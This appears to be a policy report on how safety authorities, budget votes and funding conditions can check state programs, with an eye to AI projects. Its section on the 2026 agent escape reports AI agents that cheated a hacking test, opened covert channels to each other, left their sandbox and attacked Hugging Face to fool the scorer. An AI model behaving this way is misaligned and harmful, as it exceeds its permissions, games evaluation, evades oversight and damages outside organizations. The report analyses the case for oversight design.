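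The investigation board found that safety staff at NASA's centers still got their funding from the programs they oversaw. Managers were under pressure to finish a stage of the International Space Station by February 2004, and one had sent out a screen saver that counted down to the date. The board recommended a technical authority with its own budget and no responsibility for schedule or cost. It named SUBSAFE, Naval Reactors and the nonprofit Aerospace Corporation's process for checking rockets as models.

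NASA had already been studying the first of these. In a joint report with the Navy, NASA (2002) listed the Navy's system for checking compliance among the ideas it might adopt. The report is dated December 20, 2002, six weeks before Columbia was lost, so NASA had no time to act on it, although 16 years had passed since the Rogers report.

A decision about the shuttle's July 2006 flight tested the reforms. NASA's chief engineer and chief safety officer both recorded a "no-go" because foam could still come off the tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They did not appeal, partly because the crew could have sheltered on the space station, and the flight went well. Safety officers could now record an objection before a launch, which Thiokol's engineers had failed to do. Under SUBSAFE's rules, the same objection would have kept a submarine in port until someone resolved it.

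### The Monju reactor

Monju, on Japan's west coast, was a prototype reactor designed to produce more plutonium fuel than it consumed. Japan imports nearly all its fuel and wanted the technology for energy independence. A state corporation ran the reactor, which first supplied electricity in August 1995. That December, several hundred kilograms of liquid sodium leaked from a cooling pipe and caught fire.

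The leak and fire at the Monju reactor hurt nobody and released no radiation. But the operator gave the public a video edited to leave out the worst damage and hid the rest of the footage. The deception came out within weeks and probably did the program more harm than the leak. The reactor stayed shut for more than 14 years.

Residents had been suing since 1985 to cancel the government's approval of the reactor. They lost in a district court in 2000 but won on appeal in January 2003, when judges ruled that flaws in the government's safety review made the approval void. Japan's Supreme Court reversed that ruling in May 2005. It is hard to show that the residents' victory caused any delay, because the reactor was already shut and the prefecture's governor agreed to the repairs before the Supreme Court ruled.

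Monju restarted in May 2010. In August a refueling machine weighing more than three tonnes fell into the reactor vessel, and the reactor never ran again.

After the Fukushima disaster of 2011, Japan abolished its nuclear regulator, which had belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Parliament must approve the commissioners of the new Nuclear Regulation Authority, which holds most of its meetings in public. The authority found that the operator of the Monju fast breeder reactor had missed inspections on nearly 10,000 pieces of equipment, and in May 2013 it barred the operator from preparing a restart. In November 2015 it told the science minister to find a different operator within about six months or rethink the project. The ministry couldn't find one, and in December 2016 the government decided to close Monju, which had cost more than 1 trillion yen (roughly $9 billion) and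 run for about 250 days.

The 2015 demand was legally only a recommendation, like those of the American Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. But it was harder to ignore because the restart ban was still in force, so a minister who rejected the advice would have been left with an idle reactor. Cost was also a factor, as the government estimated that a restart would cost at least 540 billion yen, partly because of the stricter rules after Fukushima. The ministers who closed Monju also decided to continue developing fast reactors.

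### The Wenzhou train collision

China's high-speed railways were a matter of national prestige, and the Ministry of Railways both ran them and regulated their safety. On July 23, 2011, one high-speed train ran into the back of another on a viaduct near Wenzhou, killing 40 people. Lightning had damaged the signaling equipment, and a design flaw made the system show the track as clear.

Passengers posted from the wreck on Weibo, a social network, before officials could control the story. Workers then buried part of a carriage at the site, which many people took for a cover-up. Rescuers found a two-year-old girl alive after officials had declared the search over. Within days, censors ordered newspapers to limit their coverage, but by then millions of people were discussing the crash.

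On August 10 the government suspended approvals of new railway projects and ordered trains to slow down, cutting the top speed on the fastest lines from 350 to 300 kilometers an hour. In December an official inquiry blamed design flaws and poor management, and the government punished 54 people. It abolished the ministry in March 2013, giving train operations to a state company and safety regulation to the Ministry of Transport.

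Corruption explains part of this. The government removed the railway minister, Liu Zhijun, over bribery in February 2011, five months before the crash. In April, his successor announced that some of the fastest trains would slow down, citing safety and cheaper tickets. The crash therefore can't explain Liu's removal or the first speed cuts, but it is a good explanation for the August order, which came 18 days after the crash and went further than the April plan. The ministry's abolition had several causes, including debts of more than 2 trillion yuan and a reform plan that predated the crash.

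The speed cuts were temporary, and trains between Beijing and Shanghai returned to 350 kilometers an hour in September 2017. Engineers had had six years to improve the signals, so the higher speed may have been safe by then, but no regulator outside the government had to agree that it was.

### What gave the authorities force

| Authority | Can it withhold approval? | Separate careers and budget? | Access to records? | Outside publicity? |
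|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUBSAFE | Yes | Partly: outside the program office, inside the Navy | Yes | Little |
| Naval Reactors | Yes | Separate from the fleet, with an eight-year director | Yes | Little |
| NASA safety staff before 2003 | No, managers could overrule them | No | Yes, but couldn't get new images | Mostly after accidents |
| Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority | Yes | Yes | Through inspections | Yes |
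| China's Wenzhou inquiry | No | No | Yes | Brief, then censored |

The power to withhold approval seems to matter most. A program that needs a signature stops if nobody signs, so a safety officer doesn't have to win an argument with someone more senior. NASA's staff had access to most records but couldn't stop a launch.

Separate budgets for safety authorities seem less essential than the Columbia board suggested, since both Navy programs worked well inside the organization they checked. Publicity had the most effect where no authority had a veto. Chinese officials slowed the trains after a public outcry, but they could speed them up again once the outcry faded.

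The Navy's safety record may also be partly due to the risk its own sailors face when a submarine fails. Shipyard designers and managers often share that risk because they go along on sea trials. This incentive isn't enough by itself, since NASA's safety system decayed even though its own crews were at risk. The incentive would be weaker in an AI program whose failures harm people outside it.

### The OpenAI agent escape

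OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account. The agents were taking a hacking test of 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. They were supposed to work alone and without internet access, but they could reach an internal server that supplied software packages. They used the server to leave each other messages and exploited flaws in its software to get onto the internet.

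About 1,200 agents used this improvised message board and some 700 joined the attack, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). They had already found a way to produce the test's answers without solving the tasks. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so their cheating would pass. But OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check for this kind of cheating, so the break-in gained them nothing.

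*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) objects to calling this a case of AI going rogue. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the models did as they were told and that the fault lay with the people who had weakened the safeguards and failed to isolate the test. The agents' recorded reasoning suggests that account is incomplete. One agent noted that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" before continuing, and others refused to take part. But Woodward and Rogoyski are right that people could have prevented it. OpenAI found that its current system for monitoring the agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. The company had such monitors but hadn't run them on this test.

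An OpenAI team had already seen unauthorized messages and internet access in late May. On July 4, the agents' traffic crashed the package server. The security staff rebuilt it, which erased the message board, and the tests resumed. The leaders who handled the crash didn't know what the board meant. By July 8 the agents had built another. Like Thresher, the system failed in a test soon after a repair. Under a rule like SUBSAFE's, someone would have had to show that the rebuilt server was safe before the tests could resume.

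Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. OpenAI identified its agents as the attackers on July 20 and admitted this publicly on July 21.

No law clearly required that admission. California requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents," but a state official testified that the hack "did not meet the threshold," according to Mission Local. Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that three of the law's four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which is hard to establish before an investigation.

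OpenAI also let two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, study the agents' behavior. They had to agree not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had handled the incident. The study covered events from July 7 (according to Forlini) or June 26 (according to Mission Local) to July 13. It left out May, when OpenAI staff first saw the warning signs.

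Even this partial disclosure led OpenAI to pause one stage of training on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold on August 26. The company attributed its wider tightening of safeguards to both the incident and the abilities of its next model. It also set clearer rules on who can stop a test and who can approve a restart. Staff who receive a severe alert are expected to pause the activity within 30 minutes unless they can show the alert is false. Yet by mid-August the company had dissolved its Preparedness team, which had monitored catastrophic risks, and given the work to other groups, according to a news summary posted by the OECD.

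### If the developer had been a classified program

If a secret government laboratory had run the same test with the same faulty package server, Hugging Face would still have found the intrusion and could have reported it on July 16. Hugging Face's report described more than 17,000 automated actions, according to KQED, so the public would have known that an AI agent had probably attacked the company, but not whose agent it was.

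The laboratory would have had the logs to work that out, as OpenAI did, but stronger reasons than OpenAI to say nothing. An admission would have revealed that the program existed, what its models could do and which software flaws they had used. Officials might have warned Hugging Face privately or asked it not to publish details. They could also have let people assume that a foreign government was responsible.

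The nearest precedent is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges and then spread to computers around the world. A security company in Belarus found it in June 2010. Two years later, *The New York Times* reported that the United States and Israel had built it, but neither government has officially confirmed this. By contrast, OpenAI admitted responsibility for its own incident five days after the victim went public.

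The public knows about the events of May and June only because OpenAI disclosed them. Without that disclosure, they would probably have stayed secret indefinitely, and other developers would have had less reason to check their own tests. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that after the disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which its models had broken into real organizations' systems.

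ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) reports that senators demanded information from OpenAI. If a government program had caused the breach, Congress could still have asked questions, but only if it knew the program was responsible. Officials might have told the intelligence or armed services committees, but they would have done so in private.

The federal reporting system that began to take shape in October wouldn't clearly fix this. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes voluntary guidance that covers near-misses and also an agent's serious breaches of its controls, even if nobody outside is affected. OpenAI's incident in May would probably have qualified. But the White House put Emil Michael, the Pentagon official from the dispute with Anthropic, in charge of designing how laboratories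 report. His office oversees much of the Pentagon's own AI work, so a Pentagon laboratory might end up reporting its failures to its own superiors.

Secrecy has one safety advantage in that classified computers often have no internet connection. Agents on such a network would have found it much harder to reach Hugging Face. But isolation would also have removed the outside victim, who was the first to tell the public about this incident.

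Private developers don't set a high standard for disclosure either. An expert quoted by Scientific American thought some other companies might have been less forthcoming than OpenAI. According to Mission Local, Reuters linked OpenAI in September to an earlier, undisclosed incident in which agents had taken over a German website. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police in October about a false tip that one of its models had sent them in July. Still, outsiders found out about both incidents within months.

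### Safety authority inside a centralized AI project

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers what would happen if the US government took over developing artificial general intelligence. Its most important proposal is a board of technical experts with binding authority from Congress over key decisions, such as whether to train a new model or give an existing one more permissions. It also proposes internal auditors, a risk team separate from the people managing the risks, and pauses at which the project must show it is safe before continuing.

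The board has the power that NASA's safety staff lacked. If the law bars training without the board's approval, the board should also be harder to disable through vacancies than the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, because a president who left seats empty would stop the project. The president could still appoint people who approve everything, so members would need long fixed terms, as at Naval Reactors, and protection from dismissal. Congress might also take away the board's powers in wartime.

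Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a dissent channel for technical staff that must resolve their objections, with a representative to keep them anonymous. Such a channel could have helped Thiokol's engineers, whose warning stopped two levels below the people who made the decision. Hastings-Woodhouse also proposes an emergency channel modeled on CRITIC, which cut the time for urgent intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. The emergency channel would have helped OpenAI less, because the people who saw the messages in May already had a fast way to report them, but nobody had grasped what the messages meant.

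Requiring reports only for a fixed list of dangerous capabilities is unlikely to be enough, since the list might not include something like an improvised message board. Hastings-Woodhouse also calls for reports at regular intervals and whenever computing power grows by a set amount. Auditors could also watch work in progress and look for broken rules, as in the Navy's functional audits, whether or not anyone has seen a danger.

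The project would also need an outside investigator after a failure. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) reports that experts called in September for a new federal agency to investigate AI incidents. The obvious model is the National Transportation Safety Board, but by law it cannot investigate crashes of aircraft operated by the armed forces or intelligence agencies. Congress would have to leave a similar exception out of the new agency's law.

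*Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a bill that would set up a standing board. An earlier Cyber Safety Review Board existed only by executive order, and in January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members while they were investigating Chinese hacking of American phone companies. A board created by statute would be harder to remove.

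*A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) cites the 9/11 Commission as a precedent for a commission on AI. The precedent is also useful for secret programs, because the 9/11 Commission had subpoena power and members and staff with security clearances, and it published a detailed account of failures inside the intelligence agencies. It was created only after nearly 3,000 people had died and victims' families had pressed a reluctant White House to accept an inquiry.

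Most of the bills before Congress in December 2026 concern private developers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three that would let a new regulator in the Commerce Department block dangerous models. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before a model is released. Like the White House testing framework, that requirement would not cover models that nobody plans to release, including the main model in the Hugging Face attack.

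Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a rule better suited to secrecy. Before each major decision, a record would be made of who decided and who objected. A supervisor could read the full record, and the government could classify its contents but not its existence. After a failure, investigators would know which document to demand and whom to question, as the court of inquiry did with Thresher's inspection results.

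They also insist that someone use or test the power to stop while independent observers watch. In a centralized project, the board could do this with little disruption by ordering an unannounced halt to a minor training run and timing how long the staff take to comply. If the director appeals to the White House instead of complying, the board will have learned that early.

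## Budget votes and conditions on public money

A state program with no customers or shareholders still depends on continued public funding. Whoever controls that funding can refuse it, delay it or attach conditions to it without first winning a lawsuit or creating a regulator. Legislatures have this power over whole programs, and ministries have it over the laboratories and companies they fund. The power is weaker under a soft budget constraint, when managers expect the money whatever they do and so have little reason to meet the conditions.

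In 2003, Congress used this power against Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon research program to find terrorists by searching people's financial, travel and medical records. In February, Congress made further spending depend on a report explaining the project. It received the report in May but still ended the funding in September. Most of the objections concerned privacy, so a legislature can stop a strategic program because of the harm it might do. But the law that ended the funding let intelligence agencies keep some of the tools under a classified annex, and journalists later reported that parts of the project had moved to the National Security Agency.

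### The American supersonic airliner

President Kennedy announced an American supersonic airliner in June 1963, a day after Pan American reserved six Concordes, the rival aircraft that Britain and France were developing together. The US government agreed to pay most of the development cost, eventually 90 percent. Boeing would repay the government through royalties, with the government breaking even after about 300 sales. The plan therefore projected a commercial return, but private investors weren't willing to fund it.

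The airliner's noise was a problem from the beginning. In 1964 the Federal Aviation Agency had military jets fly over Oklahoma City for six months, producing 1,253 sonic booms, and about a quarter of the residents surveyed said they couldn't learn to live with them. Richard Garwin, a physicist who had led a review of the project for the White House, told Congress in 1970 that the airliner would make as much noise at takeoff as 50 jumbo jets taking off together.

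The Senate voted against the airliner in December 1970, but a compromise continued its funding until the following March. The House then rejected further funding by fewer than 15 votes, and the Senate did the same on March 24, 1971, by 51 to 46. The government had already spent more than $800 million, and neither of the two prototypes was finished. The House tried to revive the project in May. Boeing said restarting it would cost at least another $500 million, and the Senate refused.

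Cost was probably the main reason. Senator William Proxmire, who led the opposition, attacked the airliner as a subsidy for wealthy travelers, and economists as far apart as Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson opposed it. But noise also weakened the financial case. By 1970 the government was proposing to ban civilian supersonic flights over land, and an airliner that could fly fast only over oceans would sell fewer copies and repay less public money.

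Safety played a smaller part. The atmospheric physicist James McDonald testified in March 1971 that a fleet of these aircraft could thin the ozone layer and cause thousands of extra skin cancers a year. The stronger scientific case about ozone came out only after the votes. There was little debate about crashes, which the aviation regulator would have dealt with before certifying the aircraft. Still, the final result would have reversed if three senators had changed sides, so an argument that mattered to only a few senators could have decided it.

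### Concorde's treaty

Britain had less freedom to cancel Concorde. It had signed a treaty with France in November 1962 to develop the aircraft and share the costs equally, and the treaty had no exit clause. British officials had wanted it that way because they feared France would pull out.

When a Labour government took office in Britain in October 1964, the country was short of foreign currency, and the estimated cost of developing Concorde had risen from about £160 million to about £280 million in two years. Within two weeks the new ministers announced a review of Concorde as part of a campaign against "prestige projects," and they told France, Britain's partner, that they wanted to reconsider. The government's lawyers warned that France could sue at the International Court of Justice. By some accounts the damages could have reached £200 million, more than Britain's half of the estimated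 cost. In January 1965 Britain agreed to continue.

Ministers wanted to leave the Concorde project in 1964 because of the expense, and safety hardly came up. Noise became a serious issue later, mainly when foreign airports had to decide whether to let the aircraft land. Development eventually cost more than £1 billion, and only 14 aircraft entered airline service.

The Concorde treaty left Britain unable to refuse the next payment, but regulators could still ground the aircraft. After a Concorde crashed near Paris in July 2000, killing 113 people, British and French authorities withdrew the aircraft's certificates of airworthiness, and it carried no paying passengers for more than a year. Countries that build AI together could face the same difficulty as British ministers did in 1964 if one partner wants to stop for safety reasons. They could avoid it by agreeing at the start that any partner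 may suspend payments after a failed safety test.

### The Clinch River reactor

The Clinch River breeder reactor in Tennessee is a useful check because opponents objected to it over safety, weapons and cost at different times. Like Monju in Japan, it was supposed to produce more plutonium fuel than it used. The government wanted it in case uranium ran short. Private utilities promised a fixed contribution of about $257 million, so taxpayers would pay for any overruns.

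President Carter tried to cancel the Clinch River Breeder Reactor in 1977 because trade in plutonium could help other countries build nuclear weapons. Congress kept paying for it throughout his term. Environmental groups also argued that a severe accident could release plutonium, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission allowed workers to begin clearing the site in 1982.

Funding ended in October 1983, when the Senate voted 56 to 40 against providing more. The expected cost had grown from about $700 million in 1972 to roughly $4 billion, and the GAO had warned that it might reach $8 billion. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly than planners had expected, and uranium was cheap. Conservative taxpayer groups had joined environmentalists in opposing the project, which made it easier for Republicans to vote against it despite President Reagan's support.

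The arguments about accidents and weapons had been available for years, but the votes changed after the cost rose and the need for the reactor faded. The supersonic airliner also lost its funding mainly because of its cost. Three American programs and one British one are far too few to estimate how often cost decides these votes, and the privacy objections in 2003 prevailed against a cheap project. Even so, people who want a legislature to stop an AI program for safety reasons will probably do better if they can also show that it costs too much, which makes budget votes a poor safeguard against a dangerous program that is cheap or popular.

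### What public auditors can force

Auditors supply much of the evidence for arguments about a program's cost, but they can't cut off its funding. The Government Accountability Office can demand records from most federal agencies and publish what it finds. It can't order an agency to run a test or stop a program, although it says agencies carry out about three-quarters of its recommendations within four years. Its power to get records is also limited. In 2002, a judge dismissed its lawsuit seeking records of Vice President Cheney's energy task force.

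The GAO can sue if officials withhold money that Congress has voted. A 1974 law restricts such withholding because President Nixon had refused to spend money on programs he disliked. An official who stopped paying an AI laboratory over a skipped safety test might therefore face a legal challenge. Congress can prevent this by writing the test into the law that provides the funds.

Britain's National Audit Office has wide access to government records but may not question the merits of a policy. It could report that a ministry had paid for a model without checking it, but not that the country shouldn't build the model. The senior official responsible for a department's spending can also object that a project is improper, unworkable or poor value. The minister can then proceed only by giving a written order, which the government normally publishes. The American energy secretary similarly has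 to put any rejection of safety advice in writing.

A good audit can take years to have an effect. In 2012 India's national auditor reported that the country's nuclear safety regulator lacked legal independence from the officials it was supposed to check. Parliament did not give the regulator a statutory basis until December 2025.

### Terms in four AI programs

None of four prominent government AI programs appears to make its money or computing time depend on passing a safety test.

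| Program | What the state provides | Safety test required? | Incident reports or outside access required? | Who checks progress | Support withheld over safety? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea's model competition | Computing chips | No, safety is part of a score | No published term | Ministry, outside experts and users | No |
| IndiaAI Mission | Cheap computing and grants | No published term | No published term | The mission and its reviewers | No known case |
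| EU gigafactories | Part of the cost of data centers | No published term | No published term | The EU's supercomputing body | No known case |
| UK Sovereign AI | Investment and computing time | No published term | No published term | The government unit that invests | No known case |

Most of the individual contracts aren't public and may contain stricter terms. But unpublished terms are hard for outsiders to check, and other developers can't learn from them.

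### South Korea's model competition

South Korea has come closest to a working system of conditional support. In 2025 its science ministry chose five teams to build national AI models and planned to eliminate teams in stages until two remained. In the first round, in January 2026, benchmark tests counted for 40 points, expert reviews for 35 and users' ratings for 25, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026). Ten of the benchmark points came from a government agency's tests of mathematics, reasoning, long texts, reliability and safety. If those five subjects counted equally, safety was worth 2 points out of 100.

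The ministry kept the same three-part weighting in the second round. Users' ratings decided that round, with a 5-point gap between the best and worst of the four teams (Money Today's *Second round of the extended match... Concerns over falling behind global models* (2026)). The company Motif lost its place even though its model scored highest of the four on a leading international index. A team with a few spare weeks would have gained more by making its model pleasant to use than by making it safer. Safety still mattered somewhat, since the evaluators praised LG AI Research for its attention to safe and trustworthy AI (Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026)), but the number of points that earned isn't public.

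The ministry treated originality much more strictly than safety. Every team had to train its model from scratch. The ministry eliminated Naver Cloud for using existing components to process images and sound, even though its total score put it among the top four teams, according to Digital Today. A team that did badly on safety, by contrast, could make up the points elsewhere.

The elimination of Naver also shows that a ministry can refuse support to one of the country's largest technology companies. By August three teams, Naver, NC AI and Motif, had lost their places, which makes the ministry's threats believable. The prize was substantial, since each surviving team received the use of 1,000 advanced Nvidia chips, which cost about 40 billion won ($30 million) to rent. When the ministry looked for a replacement team after the first round, it reserved the right to choose nobody, according to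 The Asia Business Daily.

South Korea's public AI Safety Institute could run a pass-or-fail safety test. By August 2026 it had evaluated 42 models, none of them before release, and Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026) found that it had no legal channel for receiving unreleased models. MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025) describes the institute's first published evaluation of a Korean model. That model came from Kakao, which wasn't among the competing teams. The ministry could probably give the institute early access to the competitors' models without a new law, by making that access a condition of receiving the chips.

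A safety condition on public funding could be stronger than South Korea's general AI law, which took effect in January 2026. That law requires developers of very large models to manage safety risks, but the fine for ignoring an order to correct a violation is at most 30 million won, less than a thousandth of the cost of one funded team's chips.

The third round was still under way in October 2026, and the ministry was discussing the criteria with the companies that would have to meet them, according to an official in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"* (안, 2026). Consultation can make a test fairer, but companies have little reason to ask for a safety requirement they might fail. The outside experts in *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언* (서, 2026) mostly asked for more varied benchmarks and clearer measures of usability. One warned that giving a foreign ranking too much weight would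 direct the national budget toward that ranking. By the same reasoning, less of the budget goes to safety when the evaluation gives it almost no weight.

The ministry's spending plans show a similar priority. 박 (2026), in *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*, reports figures obtained by a member of parliament. The ministry planned to spend 6.1 trillion won on AI performance and infrastructure in 2027 and 27.4 billion won on safety and trust, a ratio of 224 to 1, up from 36 to 1 in 2024. The safety budget was therefore growing much more slowly than the budget for performance and infrastructure. The ratio can't show that the safety budget is too small, because a safety test costs far less than a supercomputer.

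### Korea's frontier project

South Korea is also about to give up some of the features that made its threats believable. The government plans to put 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) into a separate project to build a model that can compete with the best open Chinese models. According to Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, companies told the ministry that they couldn't compete at that level if it kept dividing the chips among rivals. The government therefore plans to pool the resources, possibly in a single new company. Lee (2026), in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, expects the two finalists of the old competition to be chosen in February 2027 and the new project to start in March.

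This time the state would buy shares instead of lending chips, and would provide about 10,000 newer chips. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon told parliament that the change was meant to avoid favoring particular companies (서, 2026, *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"*). He also said that failure could affect the whole economy and that he would make sure the project succeeded. A manager who hears that has good reason to expect more money after a failed safety test.

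Lawmakers had trouble checking the plan. Bae said some preparatory meetings had no minutes. He offered to let lawmakers view a draft budget but not keep a copy, because the finance authorities objected. A state bank will review the investment, but only on financial grounds. The selection rules were still unsettled in October, so the ministry had time to add a safety condition, but it had not announced one.

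### India, the European Union and the United Kingdom

India's government approved the IndiaAI Mission in 2024 with a budget of a little over 10,000 crore rupees (about $1.14 billion, as converted in *Sovereign AI*, Singh and Sengupta, 2025). The mission subsidizes computing time and supports companies that build Indian models. One of its seven parts, Safe and Trusted AI, pays for research and tools but receives only about 0.2 percent of the budget. No published rule requires companies to do such work in return for computing time.

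Singh and Sengupta, of the consulting firm Accenture, argue that India lacks a coordinated way to govern how its models change after release. Updates matter because a test of the first version is weak evidence about a model that its developer has since retrained. Some uses are already sensitive. Joshi reports, for example, that rural patients can get medical advice by WhatsApp through a system built on Sarvam, one of the models the government supports. The Emirati-funded supercomputer planned for India comes with conditions, but those Joshi describes concern where the data must stay.

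The European Union's gigafactories are planned data centers for training very large models. Under the EU's funding rules, the Union can pay up to 17 percent of the cost of the computing equipment, member states contribute at least as much, and private companies pay most of the rest. In return, public bodies get some of the computing time. The conditions deal mainly with ownership, security and the supply of equipment. The EU's supercomputing body oversees the projects. No gigafactory seems to have received construction money yet, so funders have had no payments to withhold.

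A gigafactory's operator may never train a model itself, so a safety term in its funding contract would have to affect the developers who rent the machines. For example, it could require the operator to suspend any customer that failed to report a serious incident. The EU AI Act already requires developers of the most powerful models to report such incidents, but to a different part of the EU, and no published term makes computing time depend on filing those reports.

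The United Kingdom's Sovereign AI unit has up to £500 million. *Navigating AI Sovereignty* (2025), a report from Cambridge University's AI program, ai@cam, lists the unit's aims as investing in national champions, creating British AI assets and making the country an attractive partner for leading developers. The government has since published a £1.1 billion sovereignty plan, with two-thirds of the money going to a supercomputer and domestic chips (SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government's AI Sovereignty Plan*). Neither the unit nor the plan seems to have a published safety condition for recipients. The unit's agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and other foreign companies aren't binding, and ai@cam warns that the government could do little if a partner failed to deliver.

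Britain has less excuse for this gap than the others because it already has a capable tester. Its AI Security Institute tested an unreleased OpenAI model on a simulated corporate network, according to Money Today. In two of ten attempts, the model completed an attack that would take an expert about 20 hours. The institute could run similar tests on models the government pays for. But it belongs to the same department as the fund, so it would need some protection from ministers who want their investments to succeed.

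### Making the threat believable

The threat to withhold a payment adds another expected loss to the compliance inequality:

C < L + R + K + F, where F = d × e × M

A developer that skips a test faces an expected loss of F = d × e × M, where d is the chance that the funder discovers the skipped test, e is the chance that it then withholds the money, and M is the size of the payment. If the payment is $100 million and both chances are 50 percent, the developer has a 25 percent chance of losing it, and F is $25 million. That is enough to make a state laboratory run a $20 million test even if it has nothing to fear from courts, customers or investors. But if its managers think the funder would pay anyway nine times out of ten, F falls to $5 million and they skip the test, however strict the contract sounds.

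Staged payments raise e if the test comes early enough. In the earlier example, the ministry finished a $2 billion project worth only $1.5 billion because it had already spent half the money. If a failed audit had exposed the problem after $400 million, finishing would have cost another $1.6 billion, and the ministry would have saved $100 million by stopping.

Early tests can miss dangers that appear only when a model is nearly complete, so the funder can withhold a final payment until the finished model passes its safety tests. The funder risks little by refusing to pay, because most of the work is done by then and the developer still wants the money. This should work better on a company, which would lose profit, than on a ministry's own laboratory, which might ask for a larger budget the next year.

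A threat to delay a payment is often more credible than a threat to cancel it. Suppose the ministry would never cancel the $100 million but would withhold it until the laboratory ran the test. If managers saw an 80 percent chance of an eight-week delay costing the laboratory $4 million a week, the expected loss would be about $26 million. That is slightly more than the $25 million expected loss from a 25 percent chance of losing the whole payment, and the ministry would still get its model.

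A separate certifier also makes the threat to withhold payment more believable, because the ministry no longer has to decide to stop its own project. The payment isn't due until the certificate arrives, and a minister who wants to pay without one has to waive the rule openly. Under a similar American law, a major weapon can't enter full-rate production until it has finished realistic testing and an independent Pentagon test office has reported on the results. The F-35 fighter was due to enter full-rate production in 2019 but wasn't cleared until March 2024, partly because a simulator needed for the tests wasn't ready.

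The delay can be dated, but it held the F-35 program back less than it sounds, because the law allowed "low-rate" production to continue and the manufacturer delivered hundreds of jets in the meantime. The test office also depends on the defense secretary, who cut its staff by about half in 2025. A funder that wants certification to constrain a program would have to limit what the program can do without it and protect the certifier's budget.

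A funder can more easily carry out a threat to cut off a recipient that has rivals. When South Korea's ministry dropped Naver, it could give the chips to other teams and still expect a national model. With one pooled project, it would have to keep paying or go without a model. But teams that face elimination every few months may neglect whatever the judges don't measure. A pass-or-fail safety rule like the one on originality would reduce the temptation to neglect safety, because no team could improve its position by skipping the test.

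The terms also have to avoid penalizing laboratories for reporting incidents. If a laboratory loses money whenever it reports one, its staff will report fewer, and d will fall. It is better to withhold payment for hiding an incident than for having one. An outside tester with direct access to the model and its logs would make incidents harder to hide.

Computing time may be the easiest form of support to withdraw, because a developer uses it day by day. A ministry that rents the chips can suspend access within hours, while a grant already paid may take years to recover. South Korea has this power over the teams in its competition. If its new project uses the public investment to buy 10,000 chips for a company of its own, the ministry will have to rely on whatever votes or contract terms come with its shares.

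## Foreign suppliers and foreign markets

A ministry that funds an AI program can waive its own conditions but not those of a foreign government. Foreigners can press a program over safety by withholding something it needs, such as chips, or by denying it access to something it wants, such as a market, an airport or an international organization. Japan's Kansai Electric denied access when it sent back British Nuclear Fuels' product. Both kinds of pressure work only if the program wants something from abroad, and many governments fund AI to avoid relying on other countries.

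### How much the projects depend on foreigners

Most sovereign AI projects still rely on foreign suppliers. CNAS tracks more than 170 infrastructure and model projects, and over three-fifths disclose at least one foreign partner. Four-fifths of those include an American company, so US firms take part in roughly half of all projects. Nvidia supplies chips to 45 percent of the infrastructure projects.

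The share of projects in the index with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31 percent at the index's release in April 2026 to 37 percent in its August update. That figure overstates the projects' independence. For example, the entry for South Korea's A.X K1 lists only Korean partners, although SK Telecom trained the model on Nvidia chips. CNAS finds it hard to imagine any national computing project outside China doing without American technology in the near term.

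A supplier's leverage depends on what it supplies. A company that runs a model on its own servers can cut off a customer within hours. Chips keep working after delivery, so their maker can only threaten to withhold later shipments, repairs and software support. The supplier of an open-weight model has almost no leverage. Of the 25 model projects that name their base model, 14 are built on Meta's Llama, but Meta can't switch off copies that governments have already downloaded.

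### The terms on G42's chips

The best-known conditions on supplying AI technology apply to G42, an Emirati company. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and took a seat on its board. Microsoft (2024) announced that the two companies had given the American and Emirati governments binding assurances about "secure, trusted, and responsible" AI. The full agreement isn't public.

The known terms mostly concern access to the technology. G42 must verify its customers' identities and may not let Chinese firms use Microsoft's technology to train models, according to a Reuters story republished by the trading website XM. Microsoft also considered putting chips and model weights in a "vault within a vault," a separate part of the data center with restricted access. Microsoft's *Another important step in advancing responsible AI to serve the world* (2024) adds that G42 doesn't do business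 with anyone on the US government's consolidated list of restricted parties, and that a joint compliance committee meets every quarter.

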